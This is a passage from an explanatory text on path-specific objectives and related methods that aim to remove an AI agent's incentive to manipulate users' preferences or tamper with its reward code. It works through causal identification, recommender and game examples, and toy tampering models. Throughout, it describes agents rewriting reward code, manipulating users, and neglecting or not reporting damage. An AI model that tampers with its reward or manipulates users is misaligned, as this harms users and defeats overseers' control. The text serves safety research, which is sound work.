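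A default that asks for feedback avoids this problem, but the designers have to choose whom it asks and how. In the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, having the default policy ask the father instead of the mother would have changed the correct career whenever the two disagreed. If the default questioned people relentlessly, they might also give answers just to make it stop. The agent never has to carry out the default policy, so the policy can be slow or useless for the task, as long as it would leave people well informed and free from manipulation.

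For systems that affect what people want, the default also determines which changes in preferences count as natural. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines natural reward evolution as how a person's reward function would develop if the system took no action. The paper's "natural shifts" objective scores each step with the preferences the person would have had by then under this natural evolution. In the earlier example, Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist but would return to his former views if the system did nothing. Showing him a conspiracy theory earns +100 on the first step and −100 on every later one. The system therefore shows him one theory and then stops, which avoids reward lock-in.

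This objective can still lead to influence that the person comes to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but wouldn't pursue it without encouragement, and would hate being a poet if he became one. Without the system's influence, his ambition would stay the same, so the natural shifts objective still scores the system by it. The system encourages him to become a poet and keeps him writing, although he now rates each step at −10. The system gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he would otherwise have wanted.

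The paper compares eight objectives and finds a weakness in each:

| Objective | How it scores the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards changing them |
| Final reward | By the preferences they end up with | Rewards persuading them to approve afterwards |
| Initial reward | By the preferences they started with | Can lock those preferences in |
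| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but only allowing policies that leave their natural course unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate reward alone | Still allows immediate influence and limits planning |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
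| ParetoUD | By all the preferences the person could come to have, requiring each to rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Among the policies that pass its test, ParetoUD looks for one that can't be made better according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. His original preferences rule out ever showing him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist and wanted to see them.

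Decoupled approval is also myopic, because it maximises only immediate feedback. The paper's example of a problem with myopia is clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps showing clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn to stop. Decoupled approval avoids this problem only if the supervisor considers the later loss of trust when giving a rating.

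Several of these objectives depend on a definition of inaction, which the paper acknowledges is hard to establish in practice. For a recommender system, inaction could mean an empty page, posts in order of date or a random selection, and each might lead users to different opinions. The paper still treats the idea as useful for analysis, and argues that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

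Even if inaction were clearly defined, it might not be the right standard. Tutoring systems and therapy chatbots are supposed to change people, so scoring them by the preferences people would have had without help can defeat their purpose. Designers also can't tell from the numbers alone which changes to allow. The scores could be exactly the same if the system offered Bob lessons that he dislikes at first and later values, instead of conspiracy theories, yet many people would want the system to offer the lessons.

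## Estimating the counterfactual from data

A path-specific objective scores each action in a hypothetical world where the agent takes the action but the delicate state is what it would have been under the default. In Carey's recommender example, nobody can observe the clicks that the real posts would get from users who had seen only inert posts, because anyone who has seen the real posts has not seen only inert ones. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) similarly points out that no medical experiment can both give a person a treatment and withhold it.

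Designers need only the average score, though, and they can sometimes calculate it by combining separate experiments. Whether this works depends on the causal diagram.

### What experiments can show

Suppose the agent acts once. Its action affects the robust state *S* and the delicate state *Z*, and all three affect the reward *R*. If each variable has its own independent random input, the expected score of action *a* with default *ā* is

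$$\sum_{s,z} P(s \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\; P(z \mid \mathrm{do}(\bar a))\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid \mathrm{do}(a, s, z)].$$

The designers estimate each factor with an ordinary experiment. They give one group of users the real action and measure *S*, and give another group the default action and measure *Z*. In a third experiment, they set the action and both parts of the state directly and measure the reward.

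Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this is possible in larger diagrams. An effect is identifiable from experiments if their results leave only one possible value for it. The answer depends on whether the diagram contains a "recanting witness", a variable *W* between the action and the outcome with all three of these:

- a permitted path from the action to *W*
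- a permitted path from *W* to the outcome
- a path from *W* to the outcome that is not permitted

A variable *W* is called a recanting witness if, like a witness who changes their story, it behaves along one path as if the agent took the action and along another as if it didn't. Experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness, but they can if there is none and every variable has its own independent random input.

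Avin and colleagues illustrate this with the AIDS drug AZT. In their diagram, the drug can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know the drug's effect on survival with antibiotic use held at its no-drug level. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it affects survival both directly, which is permitted, and through antibiotics, which is not. If they hold painkiller use at its no-drug level instead, the effect is identifiable, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so have no permitted path to it.

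A path-specific objective has the same problem as soon as it covers two time steps. Let $A_0$ be the agent's action, and let $S_1$ be the robust state that follows. $S_1$ affects the later reward $R_2$ along two paths:

$$S_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \ \text{(permitted)} \qquad\qquad S_1 \to Z_2 \to R_2 \ \text{(forbidden)}.$$

The path $A_0 \to S_1$ is also permitted, so $S_1$ is a recanting witness. Computing the objective requires the value of $S_1$ under the real action for $S_2$, and its value under the default for $Z_2$. Removing the arrow $S_1 \to Z_2$ from the world might not help, because the agent also observes $S_1$ before its next action, and that action can affect $Z_2$.

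Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments can identify their objective only for effects over a single time step. (Their restatement of the theorem has one negative too many, which reverses its meaning, but they apply it correctly.)

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Avin and colleagues prove the negative half of the theorem by constructing two models that predict the same results for every experiment but different results for the counterfactual. The numbers in this construction also fit a small recommender example.

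On the first day, the system shows each user either a sports post or an inert post, which is the default. Some users return on the second day, and returning makes them interested in politics. The system earns 1 point for each user who has returned and is interested in politics. The sports post also earns 0.1 points on the first day. There are three equally common types of user:

| Type of user | After the inert post | After the sports post, model 1 | After the sports post, model 2 |
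|---|---|---|---|
| A | Returns | Leaves | Returns |
| B | Leaves | Returns | Returns |
| C | Leaves | Returns | Leaves |

In both models, one third of users return after the inert post and two thirds after the sports post. An experiment that assigns the posts at random therefore gives the same results in both.

If interest in politics is the delicate state, the inert post scores 1/3, or about 0.33, in either model. When the system shows the sports post, the objective uses the interest in politics that each user would have had after the inert post. The system then gets a point for a user only if that user would return whichever post they saw. No user would in model 1, so the sports post scores 0.10. Type A users would in model 2, so it scores 0.43. The system should therefore show the inert post if model 1 is correct and the sports post if model 2 is correct.

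Showing each user both posts on different days would answer the question only if the first post had no lasting effect on the user. The designers can't assume that, since lasting effects on users are the reason for protecting *Z*.

More recent work has shown that experiments can reveal more about counterfactuals than researchers once thought. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample directly, and *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) considers what else one can calculate from such samples. But a path-specific objective over two steps needs two versions of $S_1$ for the same user. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses this kind of requirement in examining which counterfactuals can be sampled through physical operations.

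### Filling the gap with assumptions

Even without further assumptions, the experiments limit the possible answers. If one third of users return after the inert post and two thirds after the sports post, the share who would return after both must be between 0 and 1/3. The two models are the extreme cases. Stronger assumptions give a single answer:

| Assumption | Share who would return after both | Score of the sports post |
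|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1/3 | 0.10 to 0.43 |
| A user's responses to the two posts are independent | 2/9 | 0.32 |
| The sports post never puts off a user who would have returned after the inert post | 1/3 | 0.43 |

The inert post scores 0.33, so the system should show it under the independence assumption but not under the last assumption. Independence is hard to defend here, because someone who likes the site will probably return after either post.

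The last assumption is an example of monotonicity, which means that a change affects everyone in the same direction, if it affects them at all. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) considers the probability that physical activity causes diabetes in someone who would otherwise not have it. No trial can measure this probability, but researchers may have good medical grounds for assuming it is zero. The paper's method assigns a cost to making that assumption, as it does to running a trial.

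Assumptions about the form of the equations can also help. Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects are identifiable in linear models even when there is a recanting witness. In such a model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, so estimating it doesn't require knowing how one user would respond to two different posts.

A simulator makes the calculation easy. The designers can:

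1. Draw a random seed and run the default, recording *Z* at each step.
2. Run the simulation again with the same seed and the real action, replacing *Z* with the recorded values.
3. Add up the rewards, and average over many seeds.

This gives the exact answer for the simulated world, but the programmer may have settled the disputed question without noticing. Suppose the simulator draws a number between 0 and 1 for each user. The user returns after the inert post if the number is below 1/3, and after the sports post if it is below 2/3. Every user who returns after the inert post then also returns after the sports post, and the sports post scores 0.43. If the simulator instead draws a fresh number for each run, the sports post scores 0.32, even though both versions match the experimental data perfectly.

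Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that the agent still has no control incentive on *Z*. So an error in the imputed value may make the agent worse at its task without giving it a reason to manipulate *Z*. But the designers also have to predict the reward an action would earn with *Z* at that value, and errors in that prediction can give the agent a reason to manipulate *Z* again.

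### Predicting clicks without the effects of earlier posts

Carey and colleagues recognized this difficulty when they proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of users' original opinions. The predictions must exclude the effect of any changes the system makes to those opinions. They suggested using a model that treats posts as independent, or training the model on data from users who each saw only one post.

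An example from the AI researcher Koen Holtman shows why the training data matter. A site suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and users leave the first time they don't click. They click on a cat post 50% of the time. They click on their first panda post only 40% of the time, but those who click on it become panda enthusiasts and click on every later panda post.

Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks per user on average, while five cat posts get just under 1, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas. With opinions held at their original values, every panda post has a 40% chance of a click and the total is 0.66, so the path-specific objective favours cats.

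Suppose the designers estimate the panda click rate from all the panda posts in their records. Every user sees the first one, and 40% of users see four more, for an average of 2.6 posts and 2 clicks per user. The estimated click rate is 77%, so the system shows pandas after all. To get the correct figure of 40%, the designers have to use only the first post that each user saw, which here means discarding more than 60% of the panda data.

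Holtman thought that one post per user would work in principle but might make recommendations much worse, because it leaves so little data. The assumption that posts are independent doesn't hold in practice. Finding out what a particular user's original opinions were is also a problem. A site can't learn much about them from one user's clicks, so it has to combine data from many similar users. This makes it hard to separate the opinions people started with from those they developed on the site.

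### Learning how preferences change

Instead of discarding the later data, designers can try to learn how recommendations change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a neural network to estimate users' hidden preferences from records of what a site showed them and what they chose. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the method repeats three steps:

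1. The network reads the user's history and gives a probability distribution over their current preferences.
2. The new recommender offers a list of items, and a choice model turns the estimated preferences into a simulated choice.
3. The method adds this list and choice to the history and returns to the first step.

The training data doesn't include users' true preferences, so training adjusts the network's estimates of them until they predict the choices users made. This requires the researchers to specify a choice model in advance. In theirs, the probability that a user chooses an item rises exponentially with how well the item matches the user's preferences.

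The same method can estimate how preferences would have developed without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues approximate this by simulating a recommender that offers random items. They then take the items users chose under the real recommender and measure how much those users would value them with the preferences they would have developed under the random one. This is close to a path-specific objective with a policy baseline, but the simulated users still choose items according to preferences that the real recommender has influenced. The measure also averages over the ways a user's preferences might have developed under the random recommender, without matching each one to a particular outcome under the real one, so it does not estimate how the same user would respond to both.

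Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each, collected under a mixture of recommenders, and kept another 2,500 for validation. The network's estimates of preferences were almost as accurate as those of an ideal method that knew exactly how preferences changed, even when the choice model was somewhat wrong. More inaccurate choice models also predicted choices less well, so developers can detect the problem with real users by comparing the model's predictions with their choices.

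The network was less accurate when it judged recommenders trained to influence users. The table shows how much users would value the items they chose if they had their natural preferences, meaning those they would have had under the random recommender. The penalised recommenders also got credit for items that suited users' initial and natural preferences.

| Recommender | True value | Network's estimate |
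|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, trained on the simulated users | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Penalised, trained on the simulated users | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Engagement only, trained on the network's predictions | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Penalised, trained on the network's predictions | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The network correctly ranked the penalised recommenders above the others. But it gave positive values to both engagement-only recommenders, whose true values were negative. These recommenders may have led users into situations that were rare in the training data. A developer could use such estimates to compare two systems, but could be falsely reassured when using them to judge whether a single system is safe.

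Real users are likely to be harder to model. Carroll and colleagues expect users' preferences to depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what a site offers, and say that learning this dependence might take much more, and more varied, data. Developers would also have to specify a choice model for real people.

### When another variable reveals the protected one

More data doesn't help if the objective depends on a combination that never occurs. In 2021, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman illustrated this with a mobile game that matches each new player against a stronger opponent. The game's matchmaking algorithm earns money when the player buys a weapon, and it can influence which one they buy by choosing the opponent's weapon. The designers want to protect the player's ranking of the weapons, so they score each match by the purchases predicted from the player's original ranking.

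Suppose a plain $5 sword and a flashy $20 sword work equally well, and new players know this. A player who loses to the flashy sword comes to believe it is better and buys it. A player who loses to the plain sword still thinks they are equal and buys the cheaper one. Either match teaches the player the same sword-fighting skill.

The method works in this case. With the original ranking, the algorithm predicts a $5 purchase after either match, so it has no incentive to choose or avoid the opponent with the flashy sword.

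Suppose the game offers a flashy mace instead of the flashy sword. The mace is just as effective as the plain sword but takes different skills. A player who loses to the mace gains some skill with maces and also comes to overrate them. In the records, players with mace skills always prefer the mace, and players with sword skills never do. The objective depends on what a player would buy if they had mace skills but still thought the weapons were equal, and no such player exists.

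Two models fit the records perfectly, one in which players buy according to their ranking and one in which they buy the weapon they know how to use.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's skill | Player's ranking | In the records? | Prediction from ranking | Prediction from skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Sword | Equal | Yes | $5 | $5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Yes | $20 | $20 |
| Mace | Mace | Equal | Never | $5 | $20 |

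An algorithm that relies on skill predicts $20 from the mace match even with the original ranking, so it chooses that match and manipulates players exactly as it would without the path-specific objective. A model that uses both variables has the same problem. If it gives weight *w* to ranking and the rest to skill, it predicts 20 − 15*w* dollars after the mace match, which is more than $5 unless all the weight is on ranking.

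If players buy according to skill, the prediction is correct and the money comes through a path the designers chose to permit, though they might then want to protect skill as well. If players buy according to ranking, the algorithm has misidentified the cause of their purchases, and nothing in its data will correct the error.

With many players, a few might learn to use the mace without changing their ranking. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist does.

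In a reply, Everitt agreed that the agent may still influence a variable as a side effect, especially when the variable is statistically related to the agent's utility. Everitt and colleagues had added "instrumental" to "control incentive" to make clear that the term doesn't cover such side effects.

Armstrong answered that the danger is greater than that, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties. The mace example supports Armstrong. The algorithm picks the manipulative match every time because it predicts that this match will bring in more money. The proof that the objective removes the incentive is still valid, but it applies to an agent with a correct causal model, and we can't tell from the records whether this agent has one.

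Holtman redrew the diagram with an arrow showing that skill and ranking are related. The designers can then protect both by predicting purchases from the player's original skill and ranking. Holtman also kept a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases, because a match can affect spending in other ways. For example, an opponent might steal possessions that the player then has to replace.

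This arrow allows the same mistake. In the records, every player who faces the mace buys one, so a model could attribute the purchase directly to the match and still predict $20. Designers could keep adding variables to the diagram and protecting them, but each addition makes the algorithm less able to increase sales. Holtman noted that choosing opponents at random would get the same result more simply.

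An experiment might do better. After the mace match, the game could show some players a message that the two weapons are equally effective. Players who believed it would have the missing combination of mace skills and the original ranking, and the game could record what they buy. This would work here because the example has only one step and therefore no recanting witness.

### Why few systems have used the method

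By 2024, only a few projects had tried to apply incentive concepts such as path-specific objectives in practical experiments. Carey attributes this partly to how much designers need to know. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users' preferences, they need either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or knowledge of how those preferences would develop naturally. Most leading AI systems did not use explicit causal models, and data about users can be expensive to obtain.

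Capable systems may learn causal models without anyone building them in. Carey discusses a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt, which implies that an agent must have a causal model of its environment if it can achieve its goals under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. But real systems can't adapt to every possible change, so their models may be incomplete. Even a complete model may be spread across millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or change it. Carey also warns that a system redesigned to remove an unsafe incentive may perform less well than the original.

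Access to the causal model might still not be enough. The theorem concerns what would happen if someone changed part of the world, which an experiment can test. A path-specific objective also depends on how the same person would have responded in two incompatible situations. Carey sees less reason to expect an agent to know this, because the two can never occur together. Carey concludes that measuring the strength of an incentive from realistic data will require either independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

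## Judging whether accidental influence is harmless

An agent with a path-specific objective can still damage the delicate state by accident, so the objective is safe only if such accidents are rare or mild. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if it is "robust against unmotivated action", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it.

The paper's example of something both manipulable and stable is a puzzle box. It comes apart easily if someone presses the right spots, but it stays together if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. A house of cards is just as easy to take apart on purpose, but any clumsy movement also brings it down.

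Computer engineers make a similar distinction between safety and security. A safe system withstands ordinary behaviour, and a secure one also withstands people who mean harm. The typed confirmation described earlier improves only safety, while a secret password would improve both. Path-specific objectives are most useful for systems that are safe but not secure. Removing the agent's motive to manipulate a system matters less if the system is already secure, and isn't enough if the system is unsafe.

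Decoupled approval, frozen preference models and counterfactual reward functions also depend on stability, because they remove the agent's incentive to manipulate but leave accidental influence possible. According to Farquhar and colleagues, earlier work on such methods had not acknowledged this dependence.

### Why some states might be stable

Stability may be a reasonable assumption for reward code, because designers can isolate the computer that runs it. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to prevent tampering indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. But that warning applies to an agent with a reason to tamper. An agent with a path-specific objective has no such reason, so the barrier only has to prevent accidental changes. A read-only file might do that even if a determined agent could get past it.

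Accidental damage to code may also be easier to notice. An agent that rewrites its reward function on purpose will choose a version that runs and gives high reward. A random change is more likely to make the program crash or return nonsense, and the operators can then restore it. This argument doesn't apply to people's opinions, because a harmful change in opinion doesn't produce an obvious error.

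Farquhar and colleagues offer a different argument for opinions. Political beliefs already withstand competitive pressures, and most people can think critically while many influences push them in different directions. A recommender that isn't trying to change anyone's mind would be one more of those influences.

The argument is weaker if a single system supplies most of what a person reads, because its influence then has less to compete with. The argument also makes the method useful in only a fairly narrow range of cases. Much of the pressure on political beliefs comes from people deliberately trying to change them. If beliefs withstand all of that, they aren't very manipulable, and there is less need to protect them. The method is useful if beliefs can resist ordinary persuasion and accidental influence but can't resist an AI system that has learned what works on each person.

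### What is left after cutting the path

A control incentive covers only the influence that an agent benefits from. Carey defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which also covers side effects. To apply it to *Z*, choose a baseline policy $\bar\pi$, a measure $\delta$ of the distance between two values of *Z*, and a threshold $c > 0$. There is an impact incentive on *Z* if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

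$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(Z_{\pi}(\epsilon),\, Z_{\bar\pi}(\epsilon)\big)\big] > c \quad\text{for some random draw } \epsilon.$$

In other words, the agent can't do as well as possible without sometimes moving *Z* away from its baseline value. The definition applies whether or not the agent gains anything from the movement. It requires *Z* to move in only one draw, so it doesn't measure how often *Z* moves.

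The two incentives have different criteria in a causal diagram:

- The diagram permits a control incentive on *Z* if a directed path runs from the action through *Z* to utility.
- It permits an impact incentive on *Z* if directed paths run from the action to *Z* and from the action to utility. These can be separate paths.

Carey proves the second criterion in two steps. If no path leads from the action to *Z*, *Z* has the same value under every policy, so the distance is zero. If no path leads from the action to utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline policy, which keeps *Z* at its baseline value. Either way, there is no impact incentive. If both paths exist, Carey needs only one model that has the incentive. One such model has an action of 0 or 1, which the variables along both paths copy. The only optimal choice is 1, which also sets *Z* to 1. If the baseline policy chooses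 0, *Z* differs from its baseline value.

To apply these criteria to a path-specific agent, the diagram needs both the real delicate state *Z* and the imputed one, $\tilde Z$:

$$A \to S \to R \leftarrow \tilde Z, \qquad A \to Z.$$

No path runs from *A* through *Z* to *R*, so there is no control incentive on *Z*. But *A* still affects both *Z* and *R*, so the diagram permits an impact incentive. Cutting the path in the objective doesn't change this. To rule out an impact incentive from the diagram alone, designers would have to remove the real arrow from *A* to *Z* or stop the agent's actions from affecting its score, and stopping them from affecting its score would leave the agent with no reason to do its task.

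In an invented example that shows the difference, an agent does one task and can choose among three actions. Careful work earns 5 points. Fast work earns 6 but has a 30% chance of overwriting the reward code with garbage that gives no points. Rewriting the code earns nothing on the task, but the new code then gives 100 points. The original code gives no points after the task. The path-specific objective uses careful work as its default action.

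| Action | Ordinary score | Path-specific score | Chance that the code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Fast work | 6 | 6 | 30% |
| Rewriting the code | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The ordinary agent rewrites the code, while the path-specific agent chooses fast work. The path-specific agent has no control incentive on the code, because holding the code at its default value would leave its score at 6. It does have an impact incentive, because its only optimal action sometimes overwrites the code, which the baseline action never does.

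Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad the damage is. Suppose the designers value the task at the points it earns and count any change to the code as a loss of 50 points. The ordinary agent is then worth −50 to them. The path-specific agent is worth 6 − 0.3 × 50 = −9, which is much better but still worse than using no agent. An agent that worked carefully would be worth 5. With the same 50-point loss, fast work would be better than careful work only if the chance of an accident were below 2%.

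In this example, ordinary work easily damages the state. Stability can also fail because harm and success tend to go together, because small changes add up, or because the agent makes no effort to prevent damage.

### Fragile states

If a state is fragile, ordinary activity harms it often, whichever plan the agent chooses. Removing the agent's motive then makes little difference.

Koen Holtman describes an extreme case in the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021). If every post available to a recommender changes users' opinions about something, the recommender will change opinions whichever post it chooses. If the posts are also "particularly stupid and viral", the changes may reinforce themselves. The path-specific objective still has some benefit here, because it gives the system no incentive to push opinions in a direction that would earn it more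 clicks.

A state can also become more fragile when an agent gets more access. A coding agent that can edit only one folder is unlikely to accidentally damage reward code stored elsewhere on the same computer. If its operators later give it wider access so it can free disk space, update shared libraries or reorganise the file system, it becomes more likely to damage that code during routine work, even though the code hasn't changed and the agent still has no reason to attack it.

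Fragility is usually the easiest failure to find, because testing for it doesn't require a skilled agent. If random or mediocre behaviour often harms the state, the state isn't stable.

### When success and harm go together

The puzzle box can be misleading because an AI agent compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score, rather than fumbling at random. Even if almost every possible plan would leave a state intact, the one the agent picks may not.

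A second invented model shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, of which 10 harm the delicate state. Each plan's path-specific score is drawn independently from a normal distribution, with the same spread for every plan, and the agent picks the plan with the highest score. Harm itself adds nothing to the score, so harmful plans have an advantage only if they tend to score well for other reasons. The last column repeats the calculation for a million plans, again with 1% of them harmful.

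| Average score of harmful plans, compared with the rest | Chance of harm, 1,000 plans | Chance of harm, 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1% | 1% |
| One standard deviation higher | 15% | 48% |
| Two standard deviations higher | 67% | 99% |

If scores are unrelated to harm, the agent picks a harmful plan only as often as such plans occur. But even a modest tendency for harmful plans to score higher makes the agent much more likely to pick one, because it chooses from the very top of the distribution. Suppose 1% of plans are harmful, and they score one standard deviation higher on average than ordinary plans. Only 0.13% of ordinary plans score more than three standard deviations above the ordinary average, but 2.3% of harmful plans do, so harmful plans make up about 15% of the plans above that level.

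If an agent also gets a bonus of ten standard deviations for causing the harm, it picks a harmful plan more than 99.9% of the time. Accidental harm is therefore always less common than deliberate harm in this model, but the size of the difference depends on how scores and harm are related. In the search over 1,000 plans, removing the bonus reduces the risk by a factor of about 100 if they are unrelated, about 7 if harmful plans score one standard deviation higher on average, and only 1.5 if they score two higher.

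Harmful plans may score worse than others, for example if damaging the reward code also crashed the computer that the agent was using for its task. If they average one standard deviation lower, the chance of harm in the smaller search falls to about 0.02%. The exact figures assume independent, normally distributed scores, and real agents don't draw their plans at random. But whenever harmful plans are more common among the best plans than among average ones, a more thorough search increases the risk.

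The last column shows that tests of one agent can understate the harm a more capable successor would cause. An agent that considers 1,000 plans might cause harm in 15% of trials, while a successor that considers a million would cause it in nearly half, even with the same delicate state, objective and share of harmful plans.

An agent's success and the harm it causes could plausibly be correlated. Farquhar and colleagues consider a user for whom the most interesting content, given their current view of the world, would also radicalise them. The recommender shows it because the user will click on it now. Carey makes a similar point about persuasive videos, which a user may prefer to click on even before the videos have changed any preference. Holding preferences at their original value makes no difference in either case, because the original preferences already favour the harmful content.

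With reward code, haste could have the same effect. Plans that skip backups, run commands with full permissions or delete files without checking them may finish sooner, and they are also more likely to damage something.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest studying such cases through the mutual information between the delicate state and utility, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. They build on Armstrong and Gorman, whose sword-and-mace example shows how shared information can undermine a path-specific objective. In that example, the game's records fit two explanations of what players buy, and an algorithm that learns the wrong one keeps choosing the manipulative match.

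That is a mistake about causes, which better data could correct. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, however, the user really is more interested in the radicalising content, so even an agent with a perfect causal model would show it.

The term "side effect" can therefore be misleading, because it means only that the agent doesn't benefit from the effect. Carey points out that a harmful side effect may still be finely tuned to the agent's objective.

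### Small changes that add up

A state that is stable against a single action may not be stable against a million. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of damaging the reward code, and nobody repairs it, the chance of damage is 63% after 1,000 actions and almost 100% after 10,000. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million actions, the chance per action would have to be about one in a hundred million.

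Opinions can change gradually, so the direction of each change matters as well as its size. Suppose each recommendation moves a user's opinion by 0.01 points on a 100-point scale. If the direction is random each time, 10,000 recommendations will typically move the opinion by about 1 point. If every recommendation pushes the same way, they could move it the full 100 points. A test of a single recommendation would show the same tiny effect in both cases.

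Feedback can make unintended changes push in the same direction. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023) describe a drawback of path-specific objectives: they don't help prevent feedback loops such as echo chambers and filter bubbles.

Imagine a user whose interest is 51% in sport and 49% in science. A recommender always shows the topic the user likes more, and each post moves 0.1 percentage points of interest towards the topic shown. The first post is about sport and raises interest in sport to 51.1%. Sport is now further ahead, so the next post is about sport too. After 400 posts, the user's interest is 91% in sport and 9% in science.

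The recommender never gained by changing the user's preferences. At each step, sport was the better choice under the preferences the user already had. Scoring every post against a baseline of the user's original preferences wouldn't help either, because sport would still win each time, by 51 to 49. Choosing between two almost equally good topics greatly affected the user but barely changed the recommender's score. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

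Deciding what counts as harm is also harder when small influences accumulate. Many people would consider one more sports video harmless. They might feel differently about a viewer losing almost all interest in science, even though no single video caused that.

### Neglect

An agent that doesn't benefit from the delicate state has no reason to look after it. Ward and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives, which "don't try to influence" a state, with impact measures, which "try not to influence" it by penalising the agent for changing it. An agent with a path-specific objective therefore won't necessarily take care to avoid influencing the delicate state.

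The earlier example can show the harm this causes. Suppose the agent has two tasks in a row and can no longer rewrite the reward code deliberately. Careful work still earns 5 points and fast work earns 6, but fast work has a 30% chance of replacing the reward code with garbage. If that happens during the first task, the agent earns nothing on the second.

An ordinary agent now has a reason to protect the code. It works carefully on the first task and fast on the second, for a total of 5 + 6 = 11. Working fast both times would earn 6 + 0.7 × 6 = 10.2 on average. The path-specific agent scores both tasks as if the code will stay intact, so it expects 12 points from working fast both times. It does that and earns 10.2 on average.

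The gap grows with the number of tasks. Over ten tasks, the ordinary agent works carefully until the last one and gets 51 points. The path-specific agent always works fast and averages about 19, because the code usually fails after a few tasks. In this situation, the path-specific objective makes the reward code less safe, because it removes the agent's incentive to protect the code along with its incentive to tamper with it.

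Even a small benefit from carelessness can lead to neglect. If careful work earned 5.99 points instead of 5, the path-specific agent would still choose fast work, which earns 6. It would also have no reason to make a backup if that took any time, or to tell the operators that the code was already broken.

The same indifference has the benefit of stopping the agent from resisting correction, as with the TI-ignoring agents described earlier. Indifference to changes in users' preferences may also be desirable. Carey points out that users of a recommender may discover new interests, and designers may welcome such changes as long as they don't result from manipulation. A system that preserved its users' preferences would hinder these changes.

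The risk therefore depends largely on whether anyone else is protecting the delicate state. If engineers monitor the reward code and keep backups, the agent's indifference may do little harm. If the code had stayed intact mainly because the agent needed it, the designers have lost a safeguard they may not have known about.

### Evidence for and against stability

A single case of an agent harming a state while doing ordinary work, with nothing to gain from the harm, shows that the state isn't stable under that kind of work. Stability is much harder to establish because it is a claim about everything the agent might ordinarily do. Farquhar and colleagues call stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree".

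They also argue that no delicate state can be stable in every possible situation. A delicate state is manipulable by definition, so some action harms it, and an agent could take that action for an unrelated reason. For example, someone dusting a puzzle box might press exactly the right spots. Claims of stability therefore have to specify a range of behaviour and an acceptable rate of harm.

A path-specific objective is only needed when the agent's actions can affect the state, so designers have to estimate how often the agent will affect it by accident. If none of its actions could affect the state, designers could prove that accidents are impossible, but deliberate tampering would be impossible too.

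Testing can give an upper bound on that rate. If an agent completes 300 independent trials without an accident, the designers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% per trial. After 3,000 clean trials, they can be as confident that it is below 0.1%. That may not be low enough for a heavily used system. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 10,000 tasks requires a rate of about one in a million, and it would take about three million clean trials to show this by testing alone.

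For a particular reward system, several kinds of evidence would make stability more plausible:

- **Access.** The designers can list the routine actions that could change any part of the reward process, including sensors, stored values and the instructions given to human raters. A short list doesn't prove stability, but it shows where accidents could happen.
- **Accidents without a motive.** They can train an agent that gains nothing from tampering and count how often it does so anyway. In the decoupled approval experiment described earlier, the agent trained directly on the true rewards tampered in 6% of episodes, which gives a measure of how fragile that simulated world was.
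- **Damage among the best plans.** They can compare how often the highest-scoring plans cause damage with how often average plans do. If the best plans cause more, tests of random behaviour will underestimate the risk.
- **Long runs.** They can let the agent work for a long time without resetting the environment. Resetting it after each task would hide small changes that accumulate.
- **Loss of protection.** They can damage the reward code slightly on purpose and see whether anyone notices. If the old agent reported or avoided such faults and the new one doesn't, they will need another way to detect them.

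Test results apply only to the agent and tasks tested. A later agent may search more plans, have more permissions or work for longer, and each of these can increase the rate of accidental influence. Designers would have to repeat the tests after any such change, even if the reward code stayed the same.

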